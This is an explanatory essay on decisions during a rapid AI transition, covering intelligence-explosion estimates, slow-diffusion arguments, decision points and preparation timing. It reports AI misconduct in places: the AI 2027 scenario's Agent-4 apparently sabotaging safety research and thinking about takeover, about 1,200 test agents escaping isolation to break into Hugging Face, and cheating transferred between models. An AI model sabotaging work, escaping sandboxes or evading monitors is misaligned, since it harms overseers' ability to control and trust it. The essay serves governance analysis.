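# Preparing for critical decisions during a rapid transition to advanced AI

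## Why would a fast AI transition make important decisions harder?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. If those systems took over most or all of that work, AI progress might speed up sharply. Companies, governments and the public would then have to make major decisions about the technology far faster than usual, and some of those decisions would be hard to reverse. Researchers have begun to ask which of these decisions people can foresee, and what they can build or agree on beforehand to help them choose well.

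*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *intelligence explosion* to mean AI speeding up its own progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable models. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s. He reasoned that a machine clever enough to rewrite itself would produce a cleverer version, which would be better still at rewriting itself, and so on, as Scientific American summarises in *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

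A *decision point* is a period in which an identifiable person or body can still choose between options with lastingly different outcomes. President Kennedy faced one in October 1962, when he could bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, invade the island or blockade it. A trend that nobody controls is not a decision point, however important, and neither is a choice that somebody can easily undo a year later.

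### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a thought experiment to show why speed matters. They compress the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925, so that every interval is a tenth as long. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis lasts about 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who talked his submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to do it.

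Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". He thought the extra days had changed the outcome, but one participant's hindsight about one crisis doesn't prove that haste makes decisions worse in general.

A fast AI transition would make important decisions harder because technology would speed up while people would not, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. If everything ran ten times faster, including thought and conversation, the same events would simply happen sooner. To illustrate the difference, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 taking its normal hundred years, with all its technical change, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have to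 understand and respond to the same inventions with a tenth of the attention.

Institutions have the same problem, because many of them run on fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If change came ten times faster, 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now, and a four-year presidential term would bring as much as forty years. Treaties take even longer. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Trial and error would probably suffer most, since a government has to wait for a policy's results before it can correct the policy, and by then the technology concerned may no longer be in use.

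Technological progress would also speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields like mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains in fields like drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A danger can therefore arrive before its remedy. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and ship vaccines and inject them one patient at a time.

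MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the compressed century would bring a rapid series of *grand challenges*, their term for developments that force consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions. Their examples range from new weapons of mass destruction to the rights of digital beings. They do not claim that the compressed century would be worse than the slow one.

### How AI research could speed itself up

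All this depends on whether such an acceleration is plausible. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems get better at AI research and so add to the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They focus on software (algorithms, data and training methods) because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

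AI systems could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers. They allow for a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

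More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because ideas tend to get harder to find. Chan and colleagues capture the balance in one number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when research labour doubles once. They start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of effective research labour, λ measures how much extra labour contributes, and β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if it is smaller, progress fades. Since *r* is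 λ divided by β, the dividing line is *r* = 1.

Chan and colleagues base their value of *r* on Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. With the averages of those estimates (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues put the first doubling at 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

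That figure needs a good deal of caution because it assumes that AI has already taken over all of AI research, that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. It is also close to the point, at about 19 months, where the equation gives infinite progress because the ever-shorter doublings add up to a finite time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit, and that economists have checked them only against growth of a few percent a year. If the gap between λ and β were half as large, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

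The more serious doubt is whether *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Their data come from years in which companies were also buying far more computing power, and some of the progress credited to software may have come from the hardware, in which case the true *r* would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make it higher. Researchers also measure labour by crude proxies, such as the number of people who publish in a field, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

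*r* leaves out other obstacles. Of these, computing power has the clearest test. On the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. Data may also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain the present rate of progress past 2028, though models can generate their own practice material in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues have only theoretical results on how much that would matter.

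A large training run can also take three months or more. This delay matters because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth can only run away to infinity if the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. The paper also describes intermediate outcomes, in which growth is faster than exponential but never runs away. Such growth could still be very fast for decision-makers.

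In September 2026 Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably approaching it. Two months later the evaluation organisation METR estimated the recent pace of improvement at Anthropic to be 1.9 times the earlier rate, with people still in control of the process, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Economists are less convinced that these gains will compound. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

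Even a true explosion in AI software would not by itself deliver a century of technology in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse connect the two with an argument about research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, because each year a given model became ten times cheaper to run and the computing power available to run models grew 2.5-fold. If human and AI research effort were equal at some date, the total would be about thirteen times as large a year later. But research effort is an input, and a laboratory with thirteen times as many ideas may still have to wait for the same experiments. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology greatly, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

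### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their whole position on delays of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products by people and firms, and the spread of their use through society. They argue that each stage has its own limit on speed, so transformative effects would take decades and institutions would have time to adapt.

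Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. They could learn how to do this only by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

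Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis-prediction tool that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already noticed.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to become gradually more automated and doubt that it will suddenly take off. Their main argument is that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so slow diffusion would limit its impact even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

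The rapid automation of 2026 has not changed their minds. When Anthropic published figures in September on how much of its research its own models carry out, Narayanan replied that automating tasks is far from automating a whole process. He argued that even automating every task would not cause a sudden change, because people would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He gave the example of software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster.

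### What survives if diffusion is slow

Much of the case for urgency would weaken if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Governments could respond to job losses and economic change as evidence came in, as they did with earlier technologies, and could leave more distant grand challenges, such as property rights in space, for later. They also argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This is a good reason to prefer preparations that are useful whether the transition is fast or slow.

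But slow diffusion does not protect against every risk. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that their argument about slow adoption concerns the labour market and does not cover misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. They also think restricting access to dangerous capabilities helps for a few months at most, until others develop the same capabilities. They recommend building resilience, for example through better cyber defences for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such defences need money and planning well before an attack.

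The argument mostly doesn't apply to the decisions that AI companies make about their own research. A company can put a new model to work on its successor without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, and Chan and colleagues warn that this could go a long way before outsiders notice. Some risks also arise before deployment. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking skills coordinated with one another, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan himself makes an exception for AI research. He regards human involvement in it as essential to staying in control, and he thinks regulating a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its own successors, would be better than limiting computing power. Whether to close that loop is a decision point in the strict sense, and a handful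 of companies could reach it early.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military uses out of their analysis. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and that the prospect alone could prompt rivals to threaten or take preemptive action. A government could have to decide whether to do so while AI had still barely affected productivity statistics.

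The dispute over *r* may matter less to decision-makers than its prominence suggests. Smith notes that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated human mathematicians, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. Slow change can be surprising too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean predictable, and they want institutions that can react quickly to unforeseen effects. Building such institutions takes legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. They see little concrete federal action in the United States so far, even on measures such as transparency and auditing that both camps support.

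## Which decisions are likely to matter most, and how can they be identified?

Closing the research loop is one of many decisions that could shape the transition, and nobody has a full list of them. In *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, Rose Hadshar (2023) suggests picturing these decisions along a timeline, each weighted by how much it changes the outcome and how easily someone can influence it. A decision is hard to influence if nobody sees it coming, and impossible to influence once it has been made. Influence also varies from person to person, depending on their resources, their contacts and how many steps separate them from, say, the US president.

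An office may have little influence over the most important decisions. A treaty might matter ten times as much as a rule on how a ministry buys software, but an official with a hundred times more influence over the rule than over the treaty should probably work on the rule. So a list of the world's most important decisions is a poor guide to what any one office should prepare for.

*Crunch time* is a period in which unusually many important decisions fall close together. Some writers use the term more narrowly; *Slowing AI*, for example, uses it for the time shortly before companies deploy critical models. That usage assumes the decisions cluster around a deployment, but Hadshar stresses that they may not cluster at all.

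### One peak, several, or none

If there is a single period ahead when decisions will matter most, people should spend the years before it gaining skills, money and contacts, and then switch to using them. But there might be several such periods with quiet stretches between them, and anyone who used up everything in the first would have nothing left for the next. Human decisions might also gradually matter less as AI systems take over, in which case waiting for a peak would be a serious mistake. The most important decisions may even have been made already. The pattern could also be different for people in government and people in AI companies.

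A single peak might last a day or five years, and it might consist of one choice by one person or thousands of choices by thousands of people.

People inside such a period might not know it. Only one company may know the key facts, commercial and political incentives may distort what people believe, and there is no agreement on which signs would count. Hadshar contrasts someone whose estimated probability that crunch time has begun jumps from 5% to 65% with someone whose estimate hovers at 48% indefinitely. The second person never gets a clear cue to change what they are doing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar problem, "boiling the frog", in which people may never agree that something serious is happening if each advance is modest.

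### Working backwards from what cannot be undone

One way to find the decisions that belong on the timeline is to start from an outcome that would be hard to reverse and work back to the last choice that could still change it. Planners can then record who decides, what the decision-makers will know at the time and when the option closes. If nobody in particular decides, or the option closes before the needed information arrives, planners can work back to an earlier choice.

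One example is the choice to let AI systems run most AI research. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, illustrates this choice with invented but specific events. By September 2027, its fictional company, OpenBrain, depends on AI systems that it can neither check nor easily replace. The newest model, Agent-4, handles the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily business. Some 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human thinking speed, and Agent-3, the older model that monitors them, is much less capable.

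OpenBrain's leaders can still order a shutdown at that point, but they would give up much more progress by doing so than they would have earlier. In June 2027 OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, and by September it makes a year's worth every week. Stopping for a month would therefore lose about one year of progress in June and about four years in September, while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

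Changing course would have been easier in April. OpenBrain had tested whether Agent-3 had really absorbed the company's rules, but the results were inconclusive. Agent-3's behaviour was consistent both with having absorbed them and with biding its time. OpenBrain used it to align the next generation anyway. The scenario doesn't mention a vote on this. Most of the people involved assumed that all was well because they had no specific evidence to the contrary.

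An earlier decision about the wording of an agreement also mattered, though it would have looked trivial at the time. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, before deployment. But it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British government knew nothing about the models OpenBrain used internally and couldn't raise the alarm about them.

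A real company could turn this into a decision with a deadline and people responsible for it. Before a model helps to train, test or monitor its successor, the head of research and the board would have to decide whether it has passed a check that doesn't rely on its honesty. They would have to decide before training started, knowing the test results and how far a rival had got. The handover would probably happen in many more steps than in the story, each too small to reach the board unless someone had agreed beforehand that it should.

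### Candidates from the grand challenges

This method needs a supply of outcomes to start from, and the list of grand challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a long one. It covers:

- AI takeover
- highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens, drone swarms and much larger nuclear arsenals
- ways of concentrating power
- ways of locking in values
- AI agents and digital minds
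- the governance of space
- new competitive pressures
- damage to collective reasoning
- the chance of missing out on shared abundance
- "unknown unknowns"

Nobody directly chooses most of these conditions. Working back from them leads to more specific decisions, six of which stand out.

| Decision | Who decides | How reversible it is | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI systems run most AI research | Leaders of a frontier developer | Reversible at first, then ever more costly as staff lose track of the work | Staff approve results they cannot check; models train and test their successors |
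| Pause or release a model | Company leaders, perhaps with government officials | A company can end a pause at any time, but may not regain a lost lead; it cannot recall published model weights | Worrying but inconclusive test results; a rival close behind |
| Put a leading AI project under state control | Head of government, legislature, company boards | Legally reversible, but hard in practice if one group controls both the state and the best AI | Security clearances for staff; joint committees; plans to seize data centres |
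| Give AI systems military and police roles | Heads of government, defence ministries | Hard once no human remains who could refuse an order | Purchases from a single supplier; systems that answer to one office |
| Grant AI systems legal status | Legislatures and courts | Hard in either direction once industries or AI systems depend on the rule | AI agents that make contracts; companies that train models to deny having feelings |
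| Allow claims on space resources | Spacefaring states, companies, treaty negotiators | Possibly permanent for other star systems, less so near Earth | Falling launch costs; new treaty talks; exclusive claims to lunar sites |

The military decision may be the hardest for outsiders to spot. According to Forethought's *Our research*, Stefan Torges argues that governments will deploy advanced AI where their powers already face the fewest checks, such as in intelligence and policing. Companies cannot enforce limits on those uses, and legislatures mostly cannot see them. The point to watch is when AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. This could happen through ordinary purchasing, one system at a time.

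Deciding the legal status of AI systems is difficult because it isn't clear whether granting them rights or withholding them would be the worse mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that rights could give AI systems a peaceful way to pursue their aims, and so less reason to seize power, but could also make it easier for them to do so. Some rights would also be hard to limit. If every running copy of an AI system had a vote, power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest. Doing nothing is also a choice, because digital minds would have no legal protection by default.

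Claims on space resources seem the most permanent of the six decisions, because MacAskill and Moorhouse think settlers could easily defend a star system against later arrivals. The case for permanence is weaker closer to Earth. According to Forethought, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse see about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it gives a decisive strategic advantage. These estimates are judgements with no track record behind them, but they are a reason to ask how each supposedly irreversible outcome could still be undone.

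The list is also incomplete in a way that no method can fix. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that someone in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's challenges, even by trying hard.

### Where scenarios put the fork

*AI 2027* places the decisive choice in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain, the company that developed it. Worried researchers tell a joint Oversight Committee, set up by OpenBrain and the US government, to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They point out that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, almost as if it had been sabotaging the work, and that probes of its internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the Chinese rival is only two months behind. Real AI leaders described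 much the same dilemma in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

AI 2027 has two endings: the oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, or OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI eventually kills everyone. In its summary, the AI Futures Project notes that the people making the choice stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. Slowing down also doesn't remove the danger of concentrated power. In the slowdown ending, the US builds a superintelligence that serves the committee, and the outcome is good largely because the committee happens to use its power well. The AI Futures Project considers slowing down the better choice but does not recommend that ending as a plan.

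By the time the committee meets, it has few options left, so earlier decisions would offer a better chance to change the outcome than the vote. Rival US companies called for regulation in July, but OpenBrain already had the president's support. China had reason to want an arms control treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats led nowhere, and by October a treaty seems extreme and unlikely.

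In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the main decision comes earlier and belongs to different decision-makers, the US and Chinese governments, at a time when they can still write laws and set up inspections. AI Futures Project published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the two governments agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even so, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. One reader objected in the comments that the scenario leaves out a simpler option with strong political appeal, a US government takeover of the AI companies. If the reader is right, state control could come before any deal with China and change who negotiates it.

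None of this is evidence that a particular choice will arise. A vote is a convenient way to split a story into two branches, and its importance depends on the rest of the plot. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. One company's committee could not settle much in that scenario, because the other companies would face the same choice and might decide differently.

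Using several scenarios helps identify the decisions likely to matter most. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test their plans against a range of futures. A decision that arises in most of them deserves more preparation than one that arises in a single scenario.

### Changes that nobody decides

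The largest changes might come without any decisive choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise the *gradual disempowerment* argument by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Governments, firms and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, fight, pay taxes and buy things. If AI systems fill those roles better, each organisation has a good reason to hand over a little more to them, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors. Human influence can then follow the gradually declining curve that Hadshar describes, even if every step is voluntary and sensible.

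Working backwards is less useful when competition drives a gradual handover of control to AI. No single handover is decisive, and a company that held back would mostly lose business to one that didn't. A body that can bind all the competitors at once could change the outcome. For example, a legislature could reserve certain powers for human officials, provided that lawmakers notice the gradual handover while voters can still influence them. This argument is about what competition could do, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that competition has mostly driven human progress so far. But a list of decision points that contained only dramatic votes would miss this risk.

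Defaults can also outlast the conditions they were made for. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the internet, where early technical protocols and laws still shape what people can do. James Tillman's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, published by Forethought, applies the idea to AI behaviour. AI companies write a *model spec*, a document that sets out how their models should behave. They present these specs as provisional, and OpenAI says it writes its own with at most the next three months in mind. Tillman gives four reasons for thinking the rules could still end up governing far more capable systems.

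Models can pass on behaviour directly, because companies train new models partly on text that older ones produced. In one experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, kept only the reasoning from attempts in which it didn't cheat, and trained another model on that reasoning without the instruction. The new model still picked up the tendency to cheat. Companies are also slow to rewrite a spec, since that means getting lawyers, engineers and executives to agree again and giving up rules that have held up over billions of conversations. Users and software developers come to rely on existing behaviour, and OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o, a model that many users liked. The public may also treat familiar behaviour as a norm, which can be useful. If people expect AI systems to be politically impartial, a government would find it harder to quietly demand a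 partisan one.

Tillman worries most about an intelligence explosion. He imagines a model whose intelligence doubles every week for two or three months. Its supervisors, already facing too many urgent decisions, would probably keep the old spec because it seemed safe, perhaps without noticing that they had made a choice. AI systems could help rewrite the spec, but they may be worse at this than at tasks with a clear measure of success. They may also be misaligned, in which case letting them edit their own rules would work to their advantage.

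The strength of these forces is uncertain, as Tillman says. Companies can train specific, easily noticed habits out of a model, and the habits of today's users don't constrain new uses. OpenAI says its Model Spec has "evolved substantially" since the first version in 2024, which suggests that inertia is weak when a company has months to make changes. This doesn't show whether inertia would also be weak if a company had only days.

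Tillman recommends writing and testing alternative specs in advance, so that a company could switch quickly. He also advises companies to look out for "wet cement" moments, when a model gains a new ability and nobody has yet set the standard for using it. This is a second way to find important decisions, starting from new features instead of disasters. His examples include how an AI agent treats people other than its user, such as how honestly it bargains with them, and what a model with camera access does with everything it can infer about someone's home. A product team may settle such questions during an ordinary launch without anyone recording that there was a choice.

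## Which decisions need preparation now, and which can wait?

Nobody can prepare for every important decision, and early work on some of them would be wasted. Suppose a calculation would take 20 years on today's computers, and computers double in speed every two years. Someone who starts now finishes in 20 years, but someone who waits six years and then buys a machine eight times as fast finishes in eight and a half. The newsletter One Useful Thing applies this "wait calculation" to AI and says that at least two major projects should have waited for better tools.

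### The case for waiting

*Which questions can't we punt?* applies the same reasoning to research on AI strategy. There are more open questions than people to work on them, and at some point AI systems will greatly increase the capacity for such research. Most work done today could then be orders of magnitude less valuable, unless it helps before that point or makes the AI help arrive sooner. The post's rough guess is that capacity will reach 100 times today's level in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Until then, researchers should concentrate on decisions that cannot wait that long. They should presume that questions about superintelligence, space or the welfare of AI systems can wait unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise. Even when a question seems able to wait, a quick first attempt is worth making in case the presumption is wrong.

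Later researchers will also know better what to work on. Toby Ord calls people "nearsighted with respect to time", because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to tackle it. In *What will AI do to (p)research?*, the economist Joshua Gans predicts that the practice of doing research now for later use will collapse once AI can produce knowledge on demand.

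How much this matters depends on how likely AI help is to come in time. One commenter on the post considered a simple case in which AI systems later either do 100 times as much work on a question, with probability *p*, or add nothing. Today's work keeps a hundredth of its value if the help comes and all of it otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − *p*) + *p*/100 of what it would have been. That is about half at *p* = 50% and about a tenth at 90%. Halving a project's value often isn't enough to change which project is best, so the commenter treated the prospect of AI help as one factor among several, not as a reason to rule projects out.

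The commenter also doubted that anyone could be more than 90% sure of timely help from AI on many questions, because outsiders might lack access to the best systems, AI might become good at engineering long before philosophy, and people might need an analysis early to persuade others. One of the post's writers disagreed, replying that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that there would be far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

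That comparison works for questions that need only thought. Another commenter pointed out that strategy research is almost purely intellectual, while other preparations, such as monitoring for new diseases, involve delays that thinking can't remove.

### Where waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of the case for waiting. They think today's manual searches for drug candidates will matter little once AI speeds up drug discovery, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology. But they describe several conditions under which waiting fails.

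Some problems may arrive before AI can help solve them. A group could use AI of middling ability to take control of a country or an AI company. If superintelligence followed, the group would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it would be easier for AI to help people who already had some power than to take over alone. AI could also damage public reasoning before anyone could use it to repair the damage.

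Some decisions also need preparation now because the opportunity to influence them may close soon. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Some bargains, such as promises to share power, are easiest to make before anyone knows who will win.

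Finally, early work can affect how soon AI helps and whom it helps. Good data and well-defined questions could make AI useful on a problem a few months sooner, which is a long time during an intelligence explosion. Civil servants in sensitive American and British posts cannot easily use the best publicly available models. If governments don't change their procurement and privacy rules, excellent AI advice might reach only the heads of a few companies and not the officials who need it.

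*Which questions can't we punt?* and MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper agree on most of this, but the post lists space governance and AI welfare among the topics that can mostly wait, while the paper lists them among those where the opportunity to act ends early. Sorting individual decisions instead of whole topics removes much of the disagreement. In space governance, rules on asteroid mining may soon set a precedent, while decisions about dividing up the galaxies can wait. In AI welfare, companies may need to avoid norms that would later be hard to undo, but they probably don't yet need a detailed procedure for a model that reports being unhappy.

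### Counting back from the decision

A simple test can help with the sorting. *Lead time* is the time between starting a preparation and being able to use it, so:

latest start = decision date − lead time

If a treaty takes 36 months to negotiate and the decision is 30 months away, work should have begun six months ago. The table applies the test to that treaty and three other preparations for decisions 30 months away. The lead times are assumptions chosen to show how the test works.

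| Preparation | Assumed lead time | Latest start | Would AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 36 months | Six months ago | Perhaps a little; governments must still negotiate and ratify |
| Change of office-holders | 24 months before a handover that is 26 months away | In two months | Hardly; the calendar fixes the handover |
| Emergency statute | 12 months to draft and win support, one to pass | In 17 months | Drafting yes, winning support less so |
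| Search for drug candidates | 60 months with today's methods, six with future AI tools | In 24 months, if the tools arrive | Yes, greatly |

The treaty's date has already passed, but working on it could still be useful. Negotiators could aim for a narrower agreement, build on an existing one or try to postpone the decision.

Delay in changing who holds office is riskier than the two months of slack suggest. If supporters of a better candidate miss the election, working faster afterwards won't help, and the incumbents will make the decision. Company boards have more freedom, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that chief executives also tend to stay for years and that replacing one can take months or longer.

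Drafting of the emergency statute should start now, even though it could wait 17 months if the decision is 30 months away. If the decision came in 12 months instead, drafting should have started last month, and legislators would have to pass whatever text was at hand. They might also find the law harder to pass, because the people it was meant to restrain would have gained power and would fight to keep it. Writing a draft early and keeping it until it is needed takes few resources.

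Only the drug search can clearly wait. With today's methods, it would finish 30 months too late even if it began now, while a search with AI tools could begin in two years and still finish on time. If the tools came late, the search would finish late and patients would suffer, but no opportunity would be permanently lost. This reasoning doesn't extend to clinical trials and manufacturing, which AI would speed up much less.

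The decision date is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Suppose governments needed the 36-month treaty by the time AI had multiplied research capacity a hundredfold. On the central guess of five years, they could start in two years. On the early guess of 18 months, they are already 18 months late, and on the late guess of 15 years, they have 12 years to spare. Planning for the average would be a mistake when starting early only means paying some extra salaries, but starting late means not having the treaty when it is needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare early preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts.

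### Paying to keep a choice open

People can also move the decision date. A choice has *option value* if it leaves other choices available until people know more, and that can make it worth choosing despite some disadvantages.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a while or without broad approval. Suppose a good outcome has a value of 100, a bad one has a value of −100, and launching now has a 60% chance of turning out well. The average value of launching now is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If a ban lasted until people knew which outcome to expect, they would launch only in the good case, and the average value would be 0.6 × 100 = 60. Even if waiting reduced this value by 5, it would still be 55.

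The numbers are invented, but they show that the ban helps only if people learn something during it and can act on what they learn. If they learn nothing, they have lost 5 and face the same gamble as before.

We would probably lose little by waiting for permission to settle the stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take about 30 billion years to get to most of the reachable galaxies, and a ten-year ban would lengthen that by about one part in three billion. We could lose much more by rushing, because a claim to a star system may be permanent.

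But delay can also destroy options. If somebody broke the ban and the bad outcome followed, careful states would have lost their chance by waiting. In the example, waiting is worse than launching at once if the probability of this is above about 22%. A ban that only careful states obeyed could therefore be worse than no ban. Other delays don't keep any options open. A government that keeps buying automated armies while it postpones rules for them is choosing to have those armies without rules.

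A ban would take years to negotiate, so negotiations would also have to start by a certain date. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose adding a clause to any new space treaty, where it might meet little resistance because so few people care about the subject yet. The terms for ending the ban would matter as much as the ban itself. One state could make the ban permanent if lifting it required every state's agreement, while a fixed expiry date might lead states to spend the intervening years preparing to race.

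### What has to come before deferring to AI

Time gained in this way is useful partly because people could use it to consult better AI systems. However, some of the questions they would want to ask are about what counts as a good answer, such as how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous outcome, or how to allow for possibilities that nobody has thought of.

People can't check an AI system's answers to these questions the way they can check its election forecasts or its proofs, because no later event will show whether the answers were right. A system with an excellent record elsewhere could still reason from standards that its developers would reject if they understood them. Asking the system to assess its own standards doesn't help much, since it would use those same standards to do so. Telling it to do what its developers would want if they were wiser leaves open what "wiser"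 means. The first systems that people trust with these questions would also help shape the next ones. So before people defer to an AI system on these questions, they need at least a rough idea of what makes deferring wise.

People can prepare by working on how AI systems reason and how much of that reasoning humans can follow. They cannot write out all the answers in advance because, as Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. *Tentatively against making AIs wise* uses the Go program AlphaGo to show why an AI system's judgments can be hard to follow. Part of AlphaGo can list the moves it rates highest but cannot explain the ratings. If an AI system had better intuitions than people about an unfamiliar moral question, people might have to accept or reject its view without knowing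 the reasons for it.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for more optimism. Philosophy needs no slow physical experiments, superintelligent systems could devise clever ways to produce philosophically competent AI, and AI can presumably imitate whatever lets humans know things about philosophy. The first reason suggests that AI could do philosophy quickly, but not that its conclusions would be correct. The second assumes that somebody could recognise philosophical competence, which is the point in dispute. The third is the most persuasive, but human philosophers disagree, so somebody would have to choose which of their habits AI should imitate.

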